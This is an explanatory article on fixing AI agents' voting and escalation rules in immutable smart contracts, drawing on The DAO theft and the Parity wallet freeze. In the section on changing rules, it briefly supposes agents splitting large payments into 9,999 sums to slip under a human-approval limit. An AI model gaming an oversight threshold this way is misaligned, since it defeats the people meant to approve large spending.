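# Fixing AI agents' coordination rules in unchangeable code: lessons from smart-contract failures

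## What does it mean to put agents' rules in code that nobody can change?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it. Since 2015, when the blockchain Ethereum opened, people have used smart contracts mostly to hold and move cryptocurrency. Some designers of AI systems now want to use them to hold AI agents' coordination rules, which determine how agents admit members, vote, divide work or refer decisions upward. The contract would be immutable, meaning that no one, including its author, could change its code after deployment. Neither an agent nor a person who had hijacked one could then rewrite the rules in their own favour. Nearly all the evidence on how such rules fare comes from cryptocurrency rather than from AI agents. Fixed cryptocurrency contracts have held large sums and attracted thieves since 2016.

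### Chains, keys, contracts and agents

A blockchain is a database that many computers keep in identical copies, without a central operator. Entries can be added but not removed. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) explain in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* that the computers accept new data that meets agreed criteria, and that if one of them alters its own copy, the others detect the mismatch. Shutting down the network is very hard because it can be rebuilt from a single surviving copy.

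An account is an address on the blockchain that can hold money and send transactions. Its owner controls it with a private key, a secret number that produces signatures anyone can check. If the owner loses the key, nobody can reset it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, likens the key to a bearer asset because whoever has it controls the account. A multisig spreads that risk by acting only when a set number of its key holders sign. Ethereum's developer page *Introduction to smart contracts* gives three of five and four of seven signatures as common arrangements. With four of seven, the holders can lose three keys and still reach the money.

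A smart contract also has an address and a balance, but no user controls it. Its code alone determines what happens to the balance. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which releases a snack when someone inserts the right coins and presses the right button, without a shop assistant. Like the machine, a contract does nothing until someone calls it, and it cannot read data from outside the blockchain. It depends on "oracles", services that write outside data onto the chain, for facts about the world.

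A language-model agent is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language, uses one or more large language models to plan, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, give roughly this definition and call several such agents working on one task a multi-agent system. On a blockchain, an agent is an account, and if the software can sign with a key, it can pay, vote or call a contract as a person would. The two technologies fit together awkwardly because, as Algithami points out, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, whereas Ethereum executes a given transaction identically on every machine. Fixing the rules in a contract therefore doesn't make the judgement of the agents that vote under them more consistent.

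### A voting rule and an escalation rule

Suppose five agents share a treasury, and three people are responsible for them. Simplified, and without the function that submits a proposal, their contract might look like this:

```
contract AgentTreasury

  members = {agent1, agent2, agent3, agent4, agent5}
  quorum  = 3           // yes votes needed
  limit   = 10,000      // above this, humans must approve
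  humans  = multisig, 2 of 3 keys

  function vote(proposal, choice)
      require caller is in members
      require caller has not yet voted on proposal
      require proposal.deadline has not passed
      record choice

  function approve(proposal)
      require caller is humans
      proposal.approved = true

  function execute(proposal)
      require proposal.deadline has passed
      require yes votes on proposal >= quorum
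      require proposal.amount <= limit or proposal.approved
      require proposal.paid is false
      proposal.paid = true
      pay proposal.amount to proposal.recipient

  function setLimit(newLimit)
      require caller is humans
      limit = newLimit
```

Each `require` line checks a condition, and if the condition is false, the call fails and nothing changes. The voting rule consists of the checks in `vote` plus the quorum, which is the minimum participation or support a vote needs to be valid (here, three yes votes). Once the deadline has passed, anyone may call `execute`, and the contract pays if every condition holds.

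The line that contains `limit` is the escalation rule. An escalation rule sends a decision to a human or a higher body when a stated condition is met, and this one holds back any payment above 10,000 until two of the three people sign. The condition has to be something a program can compute, such as an amount, a date or a count of votes. To use a rule like "ask a human if this looks dangerous", an agent or an oracle would first have to turn "dangerous" into a value on the chain, and the rule would be only as good as that report. The contract doesn't alert anyone, so software outside the chain has to detect the waiting proposal and notify the people who can sign.

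### Four things that may be fixed or open

The claim that nobody can change the rules may refer to the contract's code, its parameters, its list of members or the blockchain it runs on. Some of these can be fixed while others can still be changed.

In the treasury above, the code is fixed because no function can replace the others. The parameter `limit` is agent-immutable, meaning that designated humans can change it but the agents cannot. The quorum is also a parameter, but no function can change it, so it is as fixed as the code. The member list is fixed too. This prevents anyone from adding agents to sway a vote, but it also means that none of the five members can be removed, even if an agent's key leaks or its operator retires it.

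A single line of code can determine who, if anyone, can change a parameter. Solidity is the language programmers use to write most Ethereum contracts, and its manual's *Introduction to Smart Contracts* begins with a short program that stores one number and has a function for setting it. The function doesn't check who is calling it, so any caller can overwrite the number even though the code never changes. The example vending machine in Ethereum's documentation lets only its owner refill the stock. Without the `require` line in `setLimit`, any agent could raise the limit to a trillion, and the escalation rule would never apply again even though its code hadn't changed.

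Even the code is less rigid than "immutable" implies. Marino and Juels write that no one can alter a contract's code once it is deployed, but elsewhere add "in most cases". Rickard lists some exceptions in *Smart Contract Immutability*. The most useful one for a designer is a contract that runs instructions it fetches from a second contract. If someone can redirect it to a different second contract, they can change its behaviour while its address and its own code stay the same. To know whether a contract is fixed, one therefore has to read the code it calls as well.

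The underlying blockchain depends on agreement among people. De Filippi and colleagues explain that a change to a blockchain's own rules takes effect only as the operators of its computers install new software. Those who refuse can keep running the old version, and the network may split in two. Such a change is called a hard fork, and Ethereum's users made one in 2016 to undo the theft from an investment fund called The DAO. So even a contract with every function sealed runs on a chain that enough people, acting together, can alter. This is even more true of a private blockchain, where only approved operators take part. If a company kept its agents' rules on a chain run entirely by its own machines, the agents would be bound by the rules, but the company could still change them with little difficulty.

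### "Code is law"

People who defend unchangeable contracts often appeal to the phrase "code is law", which the American law professor Lawrence Lessig popularized for a different purpose. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) told activists to watch the software coming out of Silicon Valley ("West Coast Code") as closely as the statutes coming out of Congress ("East Coast Code"), because both determine what people are free to do. Lessig (2000) gave a fuller statement the next January in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, observing that the internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender, which protects speech and hampers police regardless of the statutes. Lessig later credited the idea to William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg. Myers quotes that passage in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* and reads it as a description rather than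 a demand.

That reading is surely right. In his essay, Lessig insists that "the code is not fixed", that people write it, and that the public should help decide what it does. He also warns against trusting code to guarantee freedom. *We Need To Stop Confusing Code For Law* (2026), from the law firm Winston Taylor, summarises the original claim as code being one of four constraints on behaviour online, alongside law, markets and social norms.

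Blockchains made a stronger reading tempting, that no one is entitled to overrule a program because no one can. On an ordinary platform, the company controls the software and can change a setting or restore an account, which De Filippi and colleagues call rule *by* code. They argue that no one can overrule the code on a public blockchain, and they call this the rule *of* code. In 2016, someone claiming to be The DAO's attacker described the money as "claimed legally through the terms of a smart contract", according to *Code is Law*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In 2022, an Ontario judge described the full theory in a suit over some $15.8 million taken from the trading protocol Indexed Finance: the code is public, users accept its weaknesses, and whatever a clever trader extracts within its parameters is lawful. The judge did not decide whether the theory was correct under Ontario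 law. A member of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had already rejected the premise, as Above the Law's *'Code Is Law'* (2019) reported, because statutes and case law apply to code as they do to any other agreement.

Courts have not since settled whether code is law. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York acquitted two brothers who had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a flaw in software that Ethereum traders relied on. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she found no material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires, and that she called Ethereum an adversarial environment with "no terms of use". She declined to say whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws the prosecutors had not invoked. The acquittal depended on what one offence requires, so it is weak support for the maxim that code is law. A month before the acquittal, a Manhattan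 jury had taken about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering over more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. The jury convicted him despite his argument, described in Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*, that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code.

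A designer of agent rules can rely on "code is law" in Lessig's sense, because the treasury contract will stop a non-member from voting. But a vote by three agents for a payment does not make the payment lawful or mean that anybody wanted it.

### Safety failures and liveness failures

Computer scientists divide program failures into safety failures and liveness failures, and *Finding The Greedy, Prodigal, and Suicidal Contracts at Scale* (2018) applies this division to smart contracts. In a safety failure, the contract does something it should never do, such as pay a thief. In a liveness failure, the contract can no longer do something it must do, such as make payments or change its rules.

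Both kinds of failure can easily happen in the treasury. If the programmer leaves out the two lines about `proposal.paid`, the recipient of one approved payment can call `execute` repeatedly until the balance is gone. This is a safety failure, and the chain records when it happened. A liveness failure can occur even if the code has no bugs. If three of the five agents lose their keys, the remaining two can't reach three votes, and no function admits new members, so the money is stuck. The chain has no record of this failure because nothing happens, and people may discover it only when they next try to pay a bill. A liveness failure can also be partial. If two of the three humans lose their keys, small payments continue, but large ones stop permanently and the limit stays at 10,000.

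A higher quorum protects the treasury better against theft but less well against lost keys. With *n* members and a quorum of *q*, a thief needs *q* keys to pass a payment alone, and the treasury freezes once *n* − *q* + 1 keys are lost. For five members and a quorum of three, both numbers are three. If the designer raises the quorum to five, the thief needs every key, but a single lost key freezes the money. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the quorum by one reduces the number of lost keys needed to freeze the treasury by one.

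The same trade-off applies to changing the rules themselves. A rule that attackers cannot alter is also one that nobody can repair, because a blockchain distinguishes callers only by their keys. Code can give access to whoever holds a certain key, or to nobody, but it cannot check whether the holder is honest. Without `setLimit`, a thief who stole two of the human keys could not abolish the escalation rule, but the humans also could not tighten it after finding that agents were splitting large payments into sums of 9,999. With `setLimit`, the thief could abolish the rule and the humans could tighten it.

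## How did The DAO lose its money to its own rules in 2016, and how was that undone?

In spring 2016 a large group of investors put the rules of a fund into a smart contract and let the contract run it. The fund was called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", the general term for a body that a smart contract governs. It had no managers. Members voted on which ventures to back, and the contract counted the votes and paid out the money. The German start-up Slock.it had written the code. DuPont (2017) estimates that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put in 11.99 million ether (Ethereum's currency). That was about 14% of all the ether in existence, worth some $150 million. Three weeks after the sale of membership tokens closed, someone began using the rule for leaving the fund to drain its ether.

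### The rules of the fund

Early buyers received 100 tokens for each ether, and each token carried one vote. Before a venture could receive money, its address had to be on a whitelist, which a group of curators controlled through a multisig requiring five of eleven signatures. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”*, explain that the curators' main job was to stop a bloc with 53% of the tokens from voting itself the whole fund. The members judged whether a venture was a good investment.

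Members then had at least 14 days to vote. A proposal passed if more tokens voted for it than against it and the turnout reached a quorum, which rose with the sum requested. The formula is in the contract's source code, which the GitHub user DeviateFish published with a commentary. Before the fund had spent anything, it came to this:

```
quorum = T/5 + (v/B) × T/3

T = all tokens,  v = ether requested,  B = ether in the fund
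```

A request for 30% of the fund therefore needed a 30% turnout, and a request for all of it needed 53.3%. Votes against a proposal also counted towards the quorum, so a small request with 12% in favour could pass if 9% voted against it but would fail if nobody did.

A minority that disagreed with the fund's direction could leave through a procedure called a split. A member proposed a new curator, usually themselves, and waited seven days. Whatever the result of the vote, everyone who had voted yes could then call a function named `splitDAO`, which was supposed to cancel their tokens and move their share of the ether into a "child DAO", a new contract with the same code. The child began with its own 27-day token sale and accepted no proposals until that ended. The member, as the child's curator and main voter, could then propose to pay the money to themselves, and that vote took another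 14 days. The DAO had no function for withdrawing ether directly, but members who wanted to leave sooner could sell their tokens.

### Paying before updating the record

The theft depended on how Ethereum handles payments to contracts. Sending ether to a person's account only transfers the ether, but sending it to another contract can also run that contract's code, which can make its own calls before the payment has finished.

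Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to an attacker's contract and 90 to other people. Its withdrawal function pays first and updates the record afterwards:

```
function withdraw()
    amount = balance[caller]
    send amount to caller       // runs the caller's code
    balance[caller] = 0
```

The attacker's contract calls `withdraw`. The fund looks up the balance, finds 10 and sends 10. When the money arrives, the attacker's code runs and calls `withdraw` again. The fund has not yet reached the line that sets the balance to zero, so it finds 10 again.

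| Call | Recorded balance | Ether sent | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2, during the payment in call 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3, during the payment in call 2 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| … | 10 | 10 | … |
| 10, during the payment in call 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

After the tenth payment, the attacker's code stops calling the function. The ten calls then finish, each setting the balance to zero. The attacker put in 10 ether and has taken out 100. Programmers call this reentrancy because the outside contract re-enters a function that is still running.

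Swapping the last two lines fixes the function, because the second call would then find a balance of zero and send nothing. Chainlink's *Reentrancy Attacks and The DAO Hack* describes another fix, a lock that makes any second call fail until the first has finished. The agents' treasury described earlier is safe from this attack only because it sets `proposal.paid` to true on the line before it pays.

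### The theft of 17 June

The DAO's version was harder to spot than the example because it involved two payments. `splitDAO` sent the member's share to the child DAO and then sent the member any reward due from past investments. The attacker used the second payment to repeat the first.

1. The attacker opened a split proposal and waited the required week. WithSecure (2016), a security firm, dates this step to about 10 June.
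2. On 17 June the attacker's contract called `splitDAO`, which worked out its share of the fund and sent that much ether to the child DAO.
3. The function went on to pay the caller's reward. This payment ran the attacker's code.
4. The attacker's code called `splitDAO` again. The lines that cancelled the caller's tokens came after the reward payment and had not run, so the function sent the same share to the child a second time.
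5. After some 20 rounds the attacker's code stopped calling, since a longer chain of calls would have exceeded the limit on a single transaction. Before the calls finished, it moved the tokens to a second address. The last lines of `splitDAO` then cancelled the tokens of an account that had none left.

The second address could do the same and pass the tokens back. According to DAO Wiki's *Attack*, a page that members of The DAO compiled, the attacker repeated the cycle roughly 250 times from each of the two addresses. The payments did not shrink along with the fund, because `splitDAO` calculated every share from the size of the fund at the first call.

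By the time the drain stopped, the child DAO held about 3.6 million ether (then worth around $53 million), nearly a third of the fund. Nobody knows why the attacker left the rest. In the terms used earlier, this was a safety failure, but the members soon had a liveness failure as well, because they could not get out. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), which Sirer wrote on the day of the attack, pointed out that any child DAO they fled to would have the same bug, so the attacker could follow them and drain that too.

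### The warnings about the bug

The weakness was well known. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a co-author of the moratorium paper recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned of reentrant contracts as early as August 2014. A blog post explained the danger again in early June 2016. Three days before the theft, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that Eththrowa, a user of The DAO's forum, had since confirmed the flaw in The DAO's own code.

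Slock.it announced a patch on 12 June and urged The DAO to adopt it. CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* quotes Slock.it's founder, Stephan Tual, as saying that the bug was not "putting any DAO funds at risk today". The funds seemed safe because the flaw was in the function that paid rewards, and The DAO had made no investments, so it had no rewards to pay. But the function sent a payment even when the amount was zero, and a zero payment still ran the recipient's code. The patch corrected the order of the lines in the reward function but left `splitDAO` unchanged, so even if the members had installed it in time, an attacker could still have used a zero payment to get back in and take the money.

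Slock.it had commissioned a private security audit of the code, which its promoters cited as grounds for assuming that the contract was secure, according to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016). Sirer says the designer of Solidity had also reviewed the code. Reviewers may have missed the flaw partly because each function looks reasonable when read alone, and the theft needed two of them together.

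### The call for a moratorium

Mark and colleagues had published their paper on 26 May, two days before the token sale ended. They argued that the voting rules would fail even if the code worked as its programmers intended, and they didn't mention reentrancy.

The worst flaw was that the rules discouraged members from voting against a proposal. Anyone who voted, either way, could not split from the fund or sell their tokens until voting closed. This mattered little to members who supported the proposal, but a member who thought it a fraud had to choose between leaving safely and voting no, which meant staying in the fund and sharing the loss if the proposal passed. Sensible opponents would therefore wait or leave, and the early count would show mostly support. Mark and colleagues describe how a large holder could exploit this in an "ambush", by making a self-serving proposal, letting it appear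 to be losing, and then casting a mass of yes votes in the last minutes. One investor already had 7.7% of the votes, and at a 20% quorum, just over 10% could be enough to win.

The curators were a weak defence against a majority willing to take the money gradually. They could recognise a single proposal that gave everything to the people voting for it, but a cartel could ask for the money in many smaller proposals that each looked like an ordinary venture. Leaving through a split was also risky, because anyone could vote for a stranger's split and follow them into the child DAO. A follower with 53% of the child's tokens could then block every payment and demand a ransom.

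Mark and colleagues proposed repairs including direct withdrawal and a grace period between the end of a vote and the payment, so that members who lost the vote could leave before the money was paid out. In the meantime, they wanted the curators to stop whitelisting proposals rather than ask members to vote everything down, because voting against proposals was the part of the system that worked worst.

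A moratorium of this kind would not have stopped the thief, because the contract checked the whitelist only for spending proposals, and a split needed no curator's approval. But the moratorium could have allowed time to replace the code.

### Why the members could not replace the code in time

The DAO did have a way to replace its code. A function called `newContract` sent all the ether in the main contract to a new one. Only The DAO itself could call it, through a successful proposal. The curators had to whitelist the new address, the vote had to stay open for at least two weeks, and turnout had to reach 53%. Even if someone had put Slock.it's patch to a vote on 12 June, the day it was announced, the vote could not have closed before 26 June, nine days after the theft on 17 June.

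*Proposal #5* (ChristophM, 2016), last updated on 2 June, had already suggested a moratorium on proposals until the members had upgraded the contract and moved the money across, perhaps in stages. A vote that opened that day could have closed on 16 June, but there was no patched code to vote for yet. Turnout would also have been hard to get. Mark and colleagues doubted that enough holders were active to meet the threshold even for changing the curators, and under The DAO's rules anyone who voted for the upgrade gave up the right to split until the vote was over. The upgrade function also left behind a side account of extra payments from late buyers, worth a few million dollars.

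These conditions made sense as protection because `newContract` moved the entire fund to an address someone chose. If it had been quick and easy to use, it would have been the best target in the contract for attackers.

### The counter-drain and the abandoned soft fork

On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016). He told users that the attacker could not withdraw any ether for about 27 days, because of the child DAO's opening period, and proposed a soft fork to hold the money there longer. A soft fork tightens a blockchain's rules, but computers running the old software still accept the new blocks (the batches in which transactions join the chain). This one would invalidate any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. Buterin stressed that it would not reverse anything.

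In the meantime, others could copy the attack. To get to the money first, a group of friendly hackers known as the Robin Hoods used the same bug to drain most of what was left, over 7 million ether, into a child DAO they controlled. That kept the money from copycats for the time being, but the new child DAO had the same waiting period and faulty code as every other.

The soft fork needed the support of the miners, whose computers then assembled Ethereum's blocks in return for fees. They were to vote by adjusting the maximum amount of computation allowed in a block. If that limit was at or below 4 million units when the chain reached block 1,800,000, on about 30 June, the freeze would begin. Two days before that, a post on Hacking Distributed (2016) showed that the freeze would expose the whole network to attack. Miners had to run a transaction to find out what it did. Under the new rule,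 an attacker could send long computations that touched The DAO only at the very end. Miners would do all the work before discovering that the transaction was invalid, and they would collect no fee, so anyone could have swamped Ethereum for almost nothing.

The miners raised the limit above 4 million within days, and the soft fork never took effect. A follow-up, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), argued that the same problem would affect any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what they do when they run, not just this one.

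### The hard fork of July 2016

The remaining option was to change the chain's own records. Wilcke (2016), *To fork or not to fork*, a developer's post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, set out the plan five days before the change was due and included the admission that "no decision is the right one". The foundation did not want to choose, so it let a public poll called carbonvote, which weighted votes by the ether behind them, determine the default setting in Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum computer. WithSecure mentions an interview in which someone claiming to be the attacker offered miners a million ether, about $12 million, if they refused to update.

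The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. It undid no transactions, although people often call it a rollback. Detrio (2017) calls it an "irregular state change" in *EIP-779*, the formal record of the change. The new software moved the ether of The DAO and its child DAOs into a refund contract without any signature from the accounts that held it, and the rest of the protocol stayed the same. The refund contract was about twenty lines long. It took a member's tokens before sending one ether for every 100 of them. The curators could collect the remainder for cases that the fixed rate did not fit. This gave members the direct withdrawal that Mark and colleagues had asked for in May.

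In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that the hard fork had moved about 12 million ether, that about 85% of miners were working on the new chain, and that the refund contract had already paid out 4.5 million ether.

Not all miners adopted the fork. Anyone who objected could start the software with an option that rejected it, and enough people did to keep the old chain going. That chain survives as Ethereum Classic, with its own currency, and there the attacker kept the 3.6 million ether. Every account that existed before the split now existed on both chains with the same key. Buterin warned that if a user signed a payment on one chain, someone else could therefore copy it to the other and spend the user's money there too.

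### Whether the fork was right

Supporters of the fork argued that the stolen money should be returned to the victims. Thousands of people had lost money through a mistake that no member had knowingly agreed to, the thief had not yet been able to spend it, and the repair affected only the accounts of The DAO and its child DAOs.

Opponents answered that the members had agreed to be bound by the code, since The DAO's published terms gave it priority over every description of it. An open letter signed "The Attacker" quoted those terms at length, though nobody has shown that it came from the thief. Sirer, who had tried to prevent the disaster, partly agreed. He argued that The DAO had no specification apart from its code, so there was no standard for calling the attacker's use of it wrong, and that on the developers' own principles the consistent response was to "call it a job well done". The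 source code supports Sirer's criticism of the documentation. A comment in it says members could halve the quorum after 52 weeks, but the code sets the period at 25 weeks.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because the terms governed what members could claim from The DAO. They could not oblige miners, who had never agreed to them, to keep running a particular version of Ethereum's software. Each operator was free to choose a version, and those who disagreed with the change kept the original chain, which still runs.

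The opponents had a better argument, which was that returning the money was unfair to everyone else who used Ethereum. Ethereum's website, which DAO Wiki quotes, promised that applications would run "exactly as programmed", with no possibility of fraud, censorship or outside interference. Patrick Murck, a lawyer at Harvard, asked whether there would be a bailout every time a smart contract failed, or only when Ethereum insiders had money in it. One user who had lost 2,000 ether to a badly written contract the year before asked, half-jokingly, to have it back. Supporters replied that this was a single remedy for a single, enormous problem, and Ethereum's users did later refuse a fork for the owners of the frozen Parity wallets. That refusal kept the exception rare, but it didn't help the user who had lost 2,000 ether and had been told the same rules applied to everybody. The case for returning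 The DAO's money was strong, but supporters never gave a good answer to the objection about equal treatment.

### An override one layer down

The DAO's contract gave no one the power to stop a split, so the only way to override it was to change the underlying blockchain. That depended on thousands of people who had no part in the fund but had a reason to care, because it held about a seventh of their currency. In his notice on the day of the theft, Buterin advised developers to avoid contracts worth more than about $10 million until they had better tools, except for systems that the community could easily repair by a hard fork. People who use a contract that holds a small company's money, or no money at all, can't expect a hard fork to rescue them.

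The override was also almost too late. The attacker's child DAO began to accept proposals on about 14 July. A payout would have taken 14 more days, but another split took only seven, and it would have moved the ether into a new contract that was not on the developers' list, which they had fixed several days before the fork. By the timings in the code, that could have happened from 21 July, one day after the fork took effect. The 27-day wait before a child DAO could accept proposals was meant to give other members who had voted for the split time to join, not to guard against theft. In May, critics of The DAO had complained about this wait, among other things, because it kept honest investors from their money.

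## How can a fixed contract lock itself for good?

On 6 November 2017, hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets stopped working when a stranger destroyed a program they all relied on. The wallets were smart contracts from Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company. Nothing was stolen, and the owners still had their keys and could see their balances on the blockchain, but no one could withdraw the money. Unlike the theft from The DAO, the freeze was purely a liveness failure, and the contracts gave the owners no function for repairing it. Voting rules can freeze in much the same way when the votes needed to change them no longer exist.

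### One library behind hundreds of wallets

Parity's wallet was a multisig, and many of its users were start-ups that had raised money by selling tokens. Storing a long program on Ethereum costs more than storing a short one, so Parity stored the full program once, as a shared "library" contract. Each customer got a thin wallet contract that held the money and the list of owners but had almost no code of its own. The security firm OpenZeppelin explained on the day of the freeze that a wallet ran the library's code on the wallet's own data, as if the code were part of the wallet. Simplified, the two contracts looked like this:

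```
contract Wallet                    // one for each customer
  library = address of Library     // fixed in the code
  owners, balance

  on receiving ether:
      accept it
  on any other call:
      run Library's code for that call, on this wallet's data

contract Library                   // one for everybody
  owners                           // empty

  function initWallet(newOwners)
      owners = newOwners

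  function pay(recipient, amount)
      require enough owners have signed
      pay amount to recipient

  function kill()
      require enough owners have signed
      destroy this contract
```

A new wallet used `initWallet` once, to record its owners. The wallets could reach only library functions that were open to outside calls, so `initWallet` had to be open. The first version didn't check whether a wallet already had owners. On 19 July 2017 a thief called it on three wallets, became the owner of each and withdrew the money. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) puts the loss at 153,037 ether, then worth over $30 million, which belonged to the start-ups Edgeless Casino, Swarm City and æternity. Friendly hackers used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets before anyone else could, and The Register's *$30 million below Parity* (2017) reports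 that they moved 377,000 ether to safety. They later returned it to the owners.

The next day Parity deployed a corrected library in which `initWallet` failed if the contract already had an owner. Parity told its users that multisig wallets created from then on were secure.

### How one call froze every wallet

The new check protected the wallets because each had owners. But the library was also a contract with its own data, and Parity had never recorded any owners in it.

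| Contract that someone calls | Data the code reads | Owners recorded | Effect of `initWallet` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's wallet | The wallet's | One or more | The call fails |
| The library itself | The library's | None | The caller can become the owner |

On 6 November a user named devops199 called `initWallet` on the library, which made them its owner, and then called `kill`. In a GitHub report titled *anyone can kill your contract*, devops199 wrote, "I accidentally killed it." The motive is unclear. HackerNoon describes someone experimenting with the July attack, while Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999* (2018) describes a clumsy attempt to fix a flaw.

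The wallets kept sending calls to the library's address, which no longer held any code. Ethereum treats a call to an empty address as a success in which nothing happens, so the wallets didn't return an error. Whenever devops199 checked whether an arbitrary address was one of a wallet's owners, the result was "true". Nobody could use this to move the money, because a payment request also did nothing. The few lines of code in the wallets themselves still accepted deposits, so people could send in ether that nobody could withdraw.

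Parity had designed the wallets without any way to link them to a replacement library, as the law firm Proskauer (2017) pointed out. The library's address was part of the wallets' unchangeable code. If the owners could have changed that address, they could have repaired their wallets within hours, but anyone else who gained the power to change it could have taken the money. In July, friendly hackers had rescued money by using the same flaw as the thief. They couldn't do that this time because the wallets had no working code left to exploit.

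Parity counted 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth about $162 million, according to International Business Times' *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*. *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)* (2025), a proposal by some of the owners, gives the same total but lists 598 wallets, 16 of which belonged to projects that had sold tokens to the public. In its breakdown, the blockchain project Polkadot had 306,276 ether and the investment platform ICONOMI had 114,939, together 82% of the total.

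Most of these owners had chosen a multisig wallet for safety, and owners of separate wallets would rarely lose their keys on the same day. But every wallet depended on the same library, so once the library was gone, the number of signers made no difference.

### The warning that Parity put off

In August, three months before the freeze, a GitHub user called 3esmit pointed out that anyone could call `initWallet` on the new library. The user wrote, as quoted by Vice, "I recommend you calling initWallet on WalletLibrary right after its deploy", which would have taken a single transaction. Parity later explained that it had read the suggestion as a "convenience enhancement" and planned to make the change in a future regular update. The code had gone through internal and community review but no formal audit.

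The misjudgement is easier to understand because the library held no money, so an attacker seemed to gain nothing by becoming its owner. The library mattered because wallets depended on it, and it had no list of those wallets.

Parity later accepted that it could have prevented the freeze by following 3esmit's advice or by removing `kill`. Removing `kill` would have been the better repair, because if Parity had made itself the library's owner, a thief with its keys could still have destroyed every wallet at once. OpenZeppelin suggested a third repair, a check that would make the library's functions fail unless a wallet was running them.

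### Why Ethereum rescued The DAO but not the wallets

Only a hard fork could restore the library. Parity's first suggestions drew harsh criticism, according to CoinDesk's *High Stakes*, and the debate then moved to a series of Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs), the formal drafts in which developers suggest changes to the blockchain.

In 2016, Vitalik Buterin wrote EIP-156, a general plan for recovering ether stuck in common ways, such as at addresses that faulty software had calculated. 5chdn, a Parity employee acting in a personal capacity, revived the plan in December 2017 and added the Parity library as one of four cases (5chdn, 2017, *EIP-156*). One developer objected that it would burden Ethereum with complicated temporary rules when a one-off list of corrections would do. 5chdn withdrew the draft in February 2018 because the four cases had too little in common, and hoped that EIP-867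 would succeed instead. EIP-867 would have given all recovery requests a standard format, but it stalled too. According to its text on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, almost all earlier requests had failed because they were ad hoc and took so much judgement to assess.

On 4 April 2018 the same developer, Afri Schoedon, published *EIP-999*, which asked only to restore the library in a version that nobody could claim or destroy. Unlike the 2016 fork, it would not have moved any ether. Even so, it lost an informal poll of ether holders. Bitcoin Magazine counted 330 votes against and 300 in favour, with 9 neutral. Brave New Coin explains that the poll weighted votes by holdings, and on that basis Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* gives 55% against and 39.4% in favour. Some people called the poll rigged, and it was not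 binding. But Parity promised not to split the chain, and a fork without a broad majority would probably have split it.

Opponents said that a rescue for one contract favoured the well connected over the many others with stranded ether. They also feared that if developers could decide who got their money back, people with large losses would have a reason to bribe them. Some thought a bailout would reward careless programming. Schoedon noticed that the objections to the two proposals conflicted, since critics of EIP-867 opposed a standing process because recoveries should be rare, while critics of EIP-999 opposed a special favour because recovery should be open to everyone.

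Another participant replied that these critics were not necessarily the same people. Suppose that of 100 users, 30 oppose every recovery, 25 want only a general process, 25 want only a single exception, and 20 would accept either. Each proposal gets 45 votes and fails, although 70 users want some kind of recovery. Nobody measured the real proportions, but two defeats don't prove that most users wanted the wallets to stay frozen.

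The DAO's rescue had won 87% of the vote in its poll, according to the *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol*. Several differences explain the gap. In 2016, doing nothing would have made a thief one of the largest holders of ether, and the waiting period set a deadline for acting. No thief stood to gain from the frozen Parity wallets, and the money could be recovered just as easily a year later. The DAO's losses had also threatened a large part of the community, while the wallets held about 0.5% of all ether. Many people saw Parity as the main victim of its own mistake. The company itself lost no ether, but it shared some of its people with Polkadot, which lost the most. By 2018, the community had also seen a hard fork produce two rival chains.

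Of these, the number of people affected probably mattered most. The owners argue that if 60% of Ethereum's users had lost money, a rescue would have come long ago, and they are probably right. The technical change in EIP-999 was much smaller than the one Ethereum had made for The DAO.

### Nine years later

The ether is still frozen. In March 2019, *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* (Wieczner, 2019) reported hopes that a recent upgrade would free the ether, but the upgrade did not. Users still suggest placing a new copy of the library at the old address, using a feature that derives a contract's address from inputs its creator chooses. Ethereum's rules would allow this, but someone would have to find inputs that produce that exact address out of 2<sup>160</sup> possibilities. A million graphics processors, each trying a billion combinations a second, would need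 more than 10<sup>25</sup> years.

The *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol* would leave the frozen ether where it is and give the owners a substitute token that they could gradually exchange for ether from other sources. *EIP-XXXX* (2026), a draft not yet numbered, again proposes restoring the library, this time through a general rule for shared libraries that an outsider has destroyed. Its supporters want a decision before Ethereum adopts state expiry, a planned change that would prune dormant data and could remove the wallets before any decision is made. One reader replied that developers would probably ignore the draft because of the precedent it would set.

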